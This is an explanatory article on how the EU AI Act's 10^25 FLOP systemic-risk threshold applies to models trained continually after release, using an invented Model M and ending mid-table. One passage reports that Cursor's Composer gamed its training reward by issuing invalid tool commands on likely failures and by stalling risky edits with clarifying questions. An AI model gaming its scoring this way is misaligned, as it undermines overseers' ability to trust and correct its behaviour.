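# AI models that pass a regulatory training-compute threshold after release

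## The EU compute threshold and models that keep training

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The law identifies the most advanced ones mainly by the amount of computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. If a company stops training a model before releasing it, the total is final at release. But some companies keep training a model while people use it, so a model can be released below the threshold and pass it months later without a new launch. The Act has no specific rule for this case, and its general provisions leave room for argument about whether the updated model is still the same model, which computing counts, and what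 the company must do and when.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are the model's weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers do most of this work in pre-training, a long run over a very broad body of text that gives the model its general abilities. Post-training follows and is usually smaller. It may use hand-picked examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A version is a saved state of the weights that is or was in use; engineers also call it a checkpoint.

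The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most language models a short formula gives a serviceable estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change each weight takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active parameters.

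The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on the same proportionality in using compute, which combines model size and quantity of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually reached.

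### What the threshold does

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider, the company or other body that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name, must test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

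A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class, but crossing it does not take the model off the market. The provider has to notify the Commission and may argue that its model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include the number of users and the model's autonomy.

A model near 10^25 FLOP is also normally regulated already. The European Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as its indicative test for whether a model that generates language (or turns text into images or video) is general-purpose. Providers of models above that figure must normally have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Crossing 10^25 FLOP adds a second, heavier tier of obligations.

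Lawmakers explained why they chose compute in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page gives the text, which starts from the premise that systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities. It acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better only after it is on the market, and describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives practical reasons for the choice. Compute correlates with capability, and developers can estimate it before training and know it before deployment. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks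 cost, which keeps the burden on well-funded developers.

The second of those advantages disappears when a model keeps training after release, because its final compute total is not yet settled on release day. Erben and colleagues also report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get gains from extra computation while a model is answering and from data generated by other models. They add that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They advise using the threshold to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to gauge a fixed level of ability. That seems the right way to treat a model that crosses the threshold gradually, since moving from 9.9 × 10^24 to 10.1 × 10^24 FLOP changes which duties apply without any sudden change in the model itself.

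The lawmakers called the threshold "initial" and expected it to change. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adjust it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. The EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Press reports of a "delay" to the AI Act refer to this regulation, which moved the main deadline for high-risk AI systems, such as those in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III, from August 2026 to December 2027. The compute threshold is still 10^25. None of the eleven changes recorded in the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* affects Article 51, and the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which flags amended passages, has no flag on that article.

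Article 43 of the Act, reprinted in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. If the provider specified the resulting changes to the system at the first conformity assessment, they do not count as a substantial modification and the system needs no new assessment. Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, has no equivalent rule.

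### Who enforces the rules, and since when

Only the Commission enforces Chapter V, acting through its AI Office. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so for a year the duties bound providers but the Commission could not punish a breach. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

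The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the AI Act Service Desk, however, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical compliance dialogues with providers, and the formal powers are reserved for cases where those dialogues fail.

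The European Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have to consider its interpretation first. For instance, the guidelines take a broad view of what a model is and treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

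### Training in production

Most chatbots' weights do not change when users praise or correct their answers. Developers adjust the weights in big chunks before deployment, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. After release, they usually do another round of training away from users and then release a new named model.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, works differently. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how it updates Composer, its coding model. Software on the user's side records how people respond to the model's output. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions with the current version into reward signals, which are scores for the model's behaviour. Its engineers use the scores to calculate an adjustment to all the weights. They test the adjusted version for anything that has become worse and,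 if the results are good, release it and collect data from it for the next round. Each round takes about five hours, so users may encounter several versions of Composer in a day.

The company hurries because this kind of reinforcement learning works best with data from the exact version being trained, and once the weights change, existing data come from a slightly different model. By the company's own figures, the gains in a live comparison between versions of Composer 1.5 were modest. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent.

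Training in this loop can also produce behaviour nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples were discarded and it avoided a bad score. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught both habits and changed the scoring. This matters to regulators regardless of the FLOP count, because a model's behaviour can drift from one week to the next after pre-release testing has ended.

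Cursor had first tried the method on Tab, a smaller-scale feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the scoring with a simplified example in which the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75 points, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive only when p exceeds 0.25, so a model that maximises its score learns to show suggestions only above that threshold. Each training cycle took between one and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28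 percent higher rate.

Shopify, the e-commerce company, runs a slower loop for an assistant that answers merchants' questions about their own shops. An automated judge scores live conversations and flags failures. Several large models then critique each failure, and the system replays the conversation with a correction and adds successful replays to the training data. Shopify retrains all the model's weights every day on all the data collected so far. It estimates that serving this traffic with a leading general model could cost $27 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its own model.

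Researchers are trying to make such loops work with more kinds of signals. Scores are scarce outside settings like code editing, where a user visibly accepts or rejects the result. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for learning from users' follow-up messages. It compares the model's original answer with the one the model would have given if it had seen the follow-up first. On real conversations, the method improved instruction-following without harming other abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes using the model's experience from deployment, including plain-text error messages, in the next round of training. Methods like these would make continual training practical for general chatbots, the models most likely to be near 10^25 FLOP.

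Periodic offline retraining also adds compute after release and could push a model over the threshold. It happens in a few large runs, each with a budget, a start date and usually a launch, so someone can calculate the new total before each run. Continual training adds a little compute every few hours and has no natural stopping point. A company can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or giving it a searchable store of past conversations. The improvement may be large even though no training has taken place.

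The public record of training in production does not establish that any model has passed 10^25 FLOP after its release. Cursor has described its training loops in detail but gives neither the size of Composer nor the compute used to train it, and Shopify's account of its assistant also omits both figures. Shopify's assistant has a narrow job, and a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks falls outside the general-purpose rules regardless of its training compute. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, but the list does not have to show when each model crossed the threshold. Even a complete list may therefore not reveal whether a model crossed it before or after release.

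### Model M

An invented case makes it possible to test the law with numbers. Model M has 100 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. Its provider pre-trains it on 13 trillion tokens, spread evenly from 1 December 2025 to 28 February 2026. By the formula above that takes

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The provider releases M in the EU on 1 March 2026, with its training compute at 78 percent of the threshold. From that day, the provider trains M on another 500 billion tokens a month, drawn from live use, and deploys the updates as they are ready. This adds 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP each month, roughly a ninth of the monthly compute used in pre-training.

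The monthly figure of 500 billion tokens is invented but plausible. With a new version every five hours, a 30-day month has 144 cycles, so each cycle uses about 3.5 billion tokens. Cursor collects "billions of tokens" for each of Composer's cycles.

The gap at release is 10^25 − 7.8 × 10^24 = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing it by 3.0 × 10^23 gives 7.3 months.

| Date (2026) | Running total for Model M |
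|---|---|
| 1 March (release) | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 31 May | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 31 August | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30 September | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| about 11 October | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP (crossing) |
| 31 October | 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP |

This simple running total counts all training on M's weights, treating training before and after release the same way. Whether the law also treats them the same way is disputed, partly because recital 111 refers to methods meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment".

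M came to market after 2 August 2025, so its provider cannot use the transition period that runs to 2027. When M crosses the compute threshold, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for ten weeks.

The crossing date is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the provider underestimated pre-training compute by 5 percent, the true total is 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP higher throughout, and M crossed the threshold about 1.3 months earlier, at the start of September. During pre-training, when M used nearly 9 × 10^22 FLOP a day, an error of that size would have shifted a crossing by less than five days.

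## When an updated model is still the same model

The running total for Model M includes training from both December 2025 and October 2026, which makes sense only if both belong to one model. The provider replaces M's weights every five hours, or about a thousand times between release and the crossing. If some of those replacements produced a new model, the provider might have several totals, all below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Act has no test for when an updated model becomes a new one.

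### The Commission's lifecycle

The European Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly for its own enforcement. The lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, even if smaller experimental runs came before it. The model remains the same model when the provider, or a contractor acting on the provider's behalf, develops it further, whether before or after release.

M's lifecycle therefore starts on 1 December 2025, all its versions are one model, and M still crosses the compute threshold in October. The provider places M on the market only once, on 1 March 2026, because the Act defines placing on the market as the first making available of a model.

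Even when an updated model still counts as the same model, the provider must keep the technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle. Once the model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider must also assess and reduce risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The Commission says it reads "model" so broadly because the boundaries between models are hard to draw. Developers train one model on another's outputs (distillation), store weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) and combine the weights of several models (merging). These steps feed into one another, and a regulator would struggle to say which one produced a new model.

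### The rule in the April 2025 draft

The Commission's staff had first proposed a narrower definition. The AI Office's April 2025 working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, separated "distinct models" from versions of a model. A provider would have a distinct model if it carried out another large pre-training run or if its modifications used more than a third of the compute in the relevant threshold.

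There were two such limits. For the duties on all general-purpose providers, the limit was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the draft's 10^22 threshold for counting as general-purpose. For the systemic-risk duties, the test was a significant change in systemic risk, which the AI Office would presume above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25. A modification between the two limits would have produced a distinct model for documentation but only a new version for risk assessment.

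M adds 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP a month, so its added compute reaches 3 × 10^24 FLOP after ten months, on 1 January 2027. Its running total is then 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, having crossed the threshold in October 2026. The draft rule would therefore not have changed M's crossing date, only what came after. A model released at 5 × 10^24 FLOP and trained at M's pace would become a distinct model before crossing, after ten months, with a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether it ever crossed would depend on whether the old compute still counted toward its total.

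The draft's passage defining distinct models did not specify whether a distinct model inherits that compute. If it does, the model in this example crosses the threshold after about 17 months. If only new training counts, it never crosses, because each distinct model uses only about a third of the threshold before another replaces it. Elsewhere in the draft, the AI Office leaned towards counting inherited compute. If a developer built a model from existing parameters, for example by starting training from them, the compute used to produce those parameters was to count towards the final model. That would have closed the loophole, though the two passages were not written together.

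The draft was less clear about whether small updates add up. It referred to "modifications" in the plural, which allows adding them together, but it set no period and no starting version for the count. Each of M's five-hour updates uses about 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so no single update reaches the lower limit of 3 × 10^21. If the updates are added together, every second one reaches it, and the provider would owe a separate set of documentation for a new model about every ten hours. Even with the higher general-purpose threshold of 10^23 FLOP that the Commission later adopted, there would be a new model roughly every three days.

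The same problem arises under the rules on high-risk AI systems, and a solution suggested there might also work here. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic review of whether a series of small updates together amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that the review would add to compliance costs. A yearly review of M on 1 March 2027 would find 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP of added training, enough for a distinct model under the draft. The date on which M became a new model would then depend on when the review was scheduled.

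The final guidelines of July 2025 dropped the rule for providers' own modifications. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, says that later development by the original provider is "never a new model". Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* records the same change. Neither firm explains the change, and the Commission gives only its general remark about boundaries. The AI Office had warned in the draft that this part was especially likely to change. The arithmetic of the ten-hour models suggests a practical motive, but this is an inference.

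### Comparing behaviour instead

Compute measures the effort that went into an update, but a large effort may change the model little. An alternative is to compare what the old and new versions do. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They aim to measure the change so that a regulator can decide how much change makes a model new.

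Their preferred method starts with a capability profile. Evaluators give each version tests of graded difficulty in four cognitive domains and work out its capability level in each. The distance between the original version and the altered one is the sum of the differences:

d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o₁ to o₄ are the original's levels and a₁ to a₄ are the altered version's. The researchers chose this distance because it adds up over successive changes, as long as no later change undoes an earlier one. Suppose M's June version gains 0.2 points in one domain and its September version gains a further 0.3 in another. The distance from March to September is 0.5, the sum of the two steps. If a later update reverses the first gain, the distance from March falls to 0.3, although the steps now sum to 0.7.

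For a continually trained model, the choice of reference version matters more than the distance formula. If evaluators compare each version of M with the one before it, every distance will be tiny and M will count as the same model indefinitely. If they always compare with the March version, they can detect gradual drift.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider a finer measure, which compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement can mislead, because two accurate models will agree often simply by both being right. The measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

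κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If two versions each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 64 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and pick the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If the versions actually agree on 90 percent of questions, κ is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated models would show.

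Capability profiles and agreement scores can give different results. Two versions may have identical profiles and still answer many questions differently. Or an update may leave the answers to every easy question unchanged but sharply improve performance on hard ones, which would shift the profile more than the agreement score. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth and the agreement score depends heavily on which questions the evaluators choose.

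Neither measure is ready to use as a legal test. The researchers set no threshold because they regard choosing one as a policy decision. They describe the testing as moderately burdensome, and running it every five hours would be more so. Capability profiles also miss changes in a model's tendencies. When Cursor's Composer learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions, its habits changed, possibly without any change in its capabilities. The researchers leave profiles of such tendencies to future work.

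Simpler measures, such as the compute or data used in a modification, might replace the tests. But fine-tuning methods differ widely in how much change they produce per unit of compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments that systematically vary one method and measure the change in capability profiles. They would set a compute limit only if compute predicts that change, whereas a flat one-third rule sets a limit without this evidence.

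A behavioural test would also not settle how to count compute. Even if M's October version behaved differently enough from its March version to count as a new model, its weights would still be the product of all the earlier training, and the regulator would still need a rule on whether the compute used in that training counts towards the new model's total.

### When another company does the training

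Recital 97 of the EU AI Act states that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", without specifying who must modify them. The Commission applies the recital to downstream modifiers, which are companies that change another provider's model without acting on that provider's behalf.

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The draft had used a third of the legal threshold, regardless of the original model's size. The Commission now prefers a relative measure because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat equivalent modifications differently.

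A third of M's training compute is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at release. This rises as M keeps training, reaching about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when M crosses the threshold.

A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a substitute threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. Before October, a modifier of M without the figure becomes a provider once its modification uses 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while one that knows M's compute at release can use nearly 80 times as much. After M joins the systemic-risk class, the limit for a modifier without the figure rises a hundredfold.

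The same training can therefore have different legal results depending on who does it. The table assumes that the trainer starts from M's release weights, which took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that if the trainer is another company, it knows this figure.

| Added training | If M's provider does it | If another company does it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Same model, total 9.8 × 10^24, no crossing | 26 percent of the original, so the company does not become a provider |
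| 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Same model, total 1.02 × 10^25, crossing | 31 percent, so the company does not become a provider, although the total exceeds 10^25 |
| 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Same model, total 1.06 × 10^25, crossing | 36 percent, so the company becomes the provider of a model above 10^25 |

In the middle row, another company trains M further with between 2.2 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This takes the total compute past the threshold, but the company does not meet the criterion for becoming a provider, and M's own provider has not done the training. The AI Office's April draft covered this case with a separate condition. If the original's compute and the modifier's together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew or should have known the original figure, the AI Office would presume that the modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model. The final guidelines have no such condition.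 However, the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or risk.

The two companies are treated differently because the original provider already has duties for the model, which continue as it trains the model further. An outside company has none until a rule makes it a provider, and the Commission does not want every small act of fine-tuning to do so. The Commission also reasons that an original provider cannot foresee, in its own risk assessment, how such a large modification by someone else will change the risk. When the outside company does become a provider, its general duties cover only the modification, so it can add to the existing documentation instead of writing its own from scratch.

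Many providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers, so it can be unclear who the modifier is. The Commission decides such cases individually and regards control over the weights as an important factor. If M's provider keeps that control, training that its customers order and pay for may count as the provider's own development of M.

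### Rollbacks, second runs and training without phases

Suppose that in November 2026 M's provider discovers a fault and restores the weights of 31 August. Those weights took 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, which is below the threshold, but M crossed it in October. On the Commission's reading, M is one model throughout, so going back to old weights does not create a new model with a lower total. (The provider's obligations for older versions are a separate matter.) The result would have been the same under the April draft in November, when M's added training was still under 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By February 2027 the updated version would have counted as a distinct model under the draft, and returning to the August weights would have meant restoring its predecessor, a situation the AI Office did not discuss. A behavioural test handles rollbacks best, because the restored version will behave as it did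 in August, however much training the provider has done and discarded since.

The Commission's definition is harder to apply to a second large pre-training run. Suppose M's provider trains the August weights on 10 trillion new tokens, which adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This run is development "downstream" of the first, so it seems to belong to M's lifecycle. But it is also a large run that builds general capabilities, which is how the Commission describes the start of a lifecycle. Orrick's "never" supports the first reading. Under the draft, any further large pre-training run by the same company clearly made a distinct model.

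The compute total is 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP whether the updated model counts as M or as M's successor, because the European Commission counts the compute behind reused weights when a developer starts a new model from them. A successor does, however, need its own documentation and training summary, and its release is a new placing on the market. If the provider instead started from random weights and trained on the same 10 trillion tokens, the new model would have a total of only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. A behavioural test would not account for the starting weights and might show that the two models are much alike.

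Some future models may have no separate pre-training phase. A developer might train a model on a single stream of web text, generated exercises and live user data from the first day, and release it once it was useful enough. The Commission's lifecycle would then have no obvious starting event. The sensible course is to treat the whole stream as the large pre-training run and start the lifecycle at the first update, so that everything that follows is one model. At M's monthly rate, such a model would take about 33 months to reach the threshold. The draft's one-third rule would have worked badly here because it measured modifications against a finished original. The version on release day could have served as that original, but the choice would have been arbitrary. Behavioural comparison would not depend on training phases, since it requires only two versions and a decision about which one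 is the reference.

### Objections to the broad lifecycle

The most direct textual objection comes from recital 97, which says that fine-tuning "may" produce a new model. If it can, it is not clear why it should matter which company does the fine-tuning. The Commission can reply that "may" leaves room for a rule about when fine-tuning produces a new model, and that a recital guides the interpretation of the Act without creating a duty. That reply is reasonable, but the Court of Justice could still find that a provider's own modification sometimes produces a new model.

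A single pre-training run can also lead to many versions. Suppose M's provider splits M after release into a coding branch and a medical branch and trains each with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each branch then has a total of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, including M's earlier training. If both branches are the same model and all of its training counts, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though no single version was trained with that much. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which suggests adding up each branch separately. But that gives a total for one line of versions, while "the model" in the lifecycle definition is broader than a single line.

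The breadth of the definition also weakens the safeguards for a model that is still below the threshold. Only providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks continuously, so M can change a great deal during its first seven months on the market while its provider has only the lighter general-purpose duties. A regulator can measure later changes to a high-risk AI system against its initial assessment, but Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems generally lack that reference point. One could ask providers to set limits in advance on how far continual training may change a model, much as Article 43 allows for high-risk systems that learn. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could guarantee such limits and doubt that one will appear soon.

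Despite these objections, treating a model and its updates as a single lifecycle has a practical advantage that the Commission does not mention. If updates could create new models without inheriting the old compute, a provider could stay below 10^25 FLOP indefinitely by declaring a new model now and then. A single lifecycle prevents this without requiring anyone to judge how much each update changed. For continual training, this advantage seems to outweigh the problems with branches and second runs, which a rule on inherited compute can largely limit.

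No such rule limits the effect on the transition period. The Commission reads the 2027 deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 as covering a model's entire lifecycle. Bird & Bird call that very welcome for the industry. If M's provider had released it on 1 July 2025 and trained it at the same pace, M would have crossed the threshold around 10 February 2026, almost 18 months before the compliance deadline. A competitor that released a newly trained model of the same size on that day would have had to meet the systemic-risk duties immediately.

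## Which computing work counts as training after release

Treating Model M and its updates as one model gives them a single compute total, but the provider still has to decide what to include in it. M's running total so far covers only the weight updates, at 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP a month. A provider that trains on live use also generates text, scores it, tests new versions and abandons some of them, and this work can take more compute than the updates. Whether compute used after release counts at all is disputed. If it does, the date M crosses the threshold depends heavily on which of these activities the provider must include.

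### The Commission's counting rule

The European Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly contributes to updating the weights always counts. The Commission gives no complete list because training methods vary widely and change quickly.

Providers count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the best 10.

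The provider can leave out the compute for:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell them from other public data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data
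- training a parent model whose outputs then teach this one, as in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusions for parent and auxiliary models cover only training those models. Running a reward model to score M's answers is not a listed exclusion, so it probably counts under the general rule.

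This broad count applies only to assessing whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to weight updates, so compute used to generate data does not count toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

### Narrower and broader rules

Erben and colleagues also start from a presumption of inclusion, but their test excludes more computation. Under their test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating synthetic data that could just as well train another model does not count, even if the provider does it itself. They compare such data to an ordinary dataset and note that the compute behind each sample varies enormously with how many samples the developer rejects. They concede that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation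 among the activities that count.

Their clearest case for inclusion is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11. The moves were useful mainly for training that version of the system, so the search counts as training. Leaving it out would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

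The researchers would also excuse providers from tracking minor operations in detail if these together made up less than 20 percent of training compute, unless the regulator asked. This exemption would work badly for M, whose post-release training stays below 20 percent of the total until mid-September 2026, less than a month before M crosses the threshold. The Commission's guidelines have no such exemption.

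Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, including discarded branches and the training of teacher models. Their main worry is that a developer could train a large model, use its outputs to train a smaller one with little compute, and report only the compute used for the smaller model. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. The Commission's exclusion for parent models allows this kind of omission.

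| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, discarded samples included | Counts only if the data depend on the model's current state | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Normally does not count | Counts, unless the teacher was already openly available |
| Abandoned branches | Do not count if only people learned from them | Do not count | Count |
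| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Counts | Counts | Exempt if it does not also improve capabilities |

The Commission's exclusion for public data also creates a loophole, because a provider could publish its synthetic data and stop counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the developer released shortly before development began, for example within six months. For a continually trained model, this rule would have to cover resources released shortly before each update.

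### Updates, generated attempts, branches and merges

M's provider trains it on 500 billion tokens a month, and the amount of compute that counts as training depends on where the tokens come from. If they are newly published human text, only the compute used to update M counts. In reinforcement learning, M first generates its attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Generating 500 billion tokens adds 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP a month to the count.

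If the provider keeps only the best tenth of the attempts, M must generate 5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times as much as the updates. A separate model ten times M's size would use the same amount of compute to generate the 500 billion tokens once.

| Source of the month's 500 billion training tokens | Compute counted per month | Crossing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
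| New human text | 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP | about 11 October |
| M's own attempts, all kept | 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP | mid-August |
| M's own attempts, one in ten kept | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | late April |

Abandoned branches are harder to classify. An update that fails its tests and never reaches users adds nothing to M's capabilities, so its compute seems to fall outside the general rule. But the provider might train ten candidate updates in every cycle and use an automatic test to pick the best. The nine rejected updates would resemble the 90 discarded samples in the Commission's example, since the provider needed all ten to find the best one. They also would not fit the exclusion for lessons learnt by people, because nobody has to learn anything from the comparison. Counting all ten seems the better reading, although the guidelines do not mention the case. M's monthly figure would then rise to 3.0 ×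 10^24 FLOP, and M would cross the threshold earlier, in late March.

An update that reaches users and is later reversed probably still counts, since it contributed to M's capabilities while it was in use.

When a provider merges several sets of weights, the European Commission counts the compute used to train each of them. If M's provider merged its coding and medical branches, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP with their shared training counted once, or 1.8 × 10^25 with it counted for each branch. Erben and colleagues recommend counting it once, which makes sense because the provider did that training only once. Averaging successive versions from a single line of training adds almost nothing to the total, since each version's compute already includes the compute used for the one before it.

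### When answers to users become training data

The hardest case arises when M generates text to serve its users and the provider later trains on some of it. Suppose M answers users with one trillion tokens a day. Generating them takes

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

At release, M is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. If every answer counted as synthetic data, M would cross it in 11 days, on about 12 March 2026.

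The provider trains on only a small part of this text, one token in sixty if all 500 billion of its monthly training tokens come from M's answers.

The rule on discarded data supports counting all of the answers, because they are not publicly accessible and the provider trains on some and discards the rest. If the provider chooses by ranking answers against each other, even the rejected ones affect the result. They would then count under the very broad test in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which includes any computation whose result could have changed the model's output.

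There is also a risk of avoidance. A provider that generates practice attempts on its own computers has to count them, so it could move the practice into its live service and declare less compute for the same gain in ability. Live answers can even be better training material. In Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the company says that training on them avoids the errors that come from simulating users. (Cursor itself would first face the test for downstream modifiers, since it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.)

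However, recital 111 refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". M's provider answers a user's question because the user asked it, and would use that compute even if it never trained M again, but the developer in the Commission's example generates the 100 samples to choose among them.

Counting every answer would also make the threshold a measure of popularity. Two copies of M with the same training could have very different totals because one had more users. The Act already lets the Commission consider the number of users separately when it designates a model. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that existing compute thresholds attach no duties to inference, the work of running a trained model. Erben and colleagues likewise exclude inference by downstream users from the count, unless a developer builds it into the training process.

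| Answers counted | Compute per month, with updates | Crossing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP | about 11 October |
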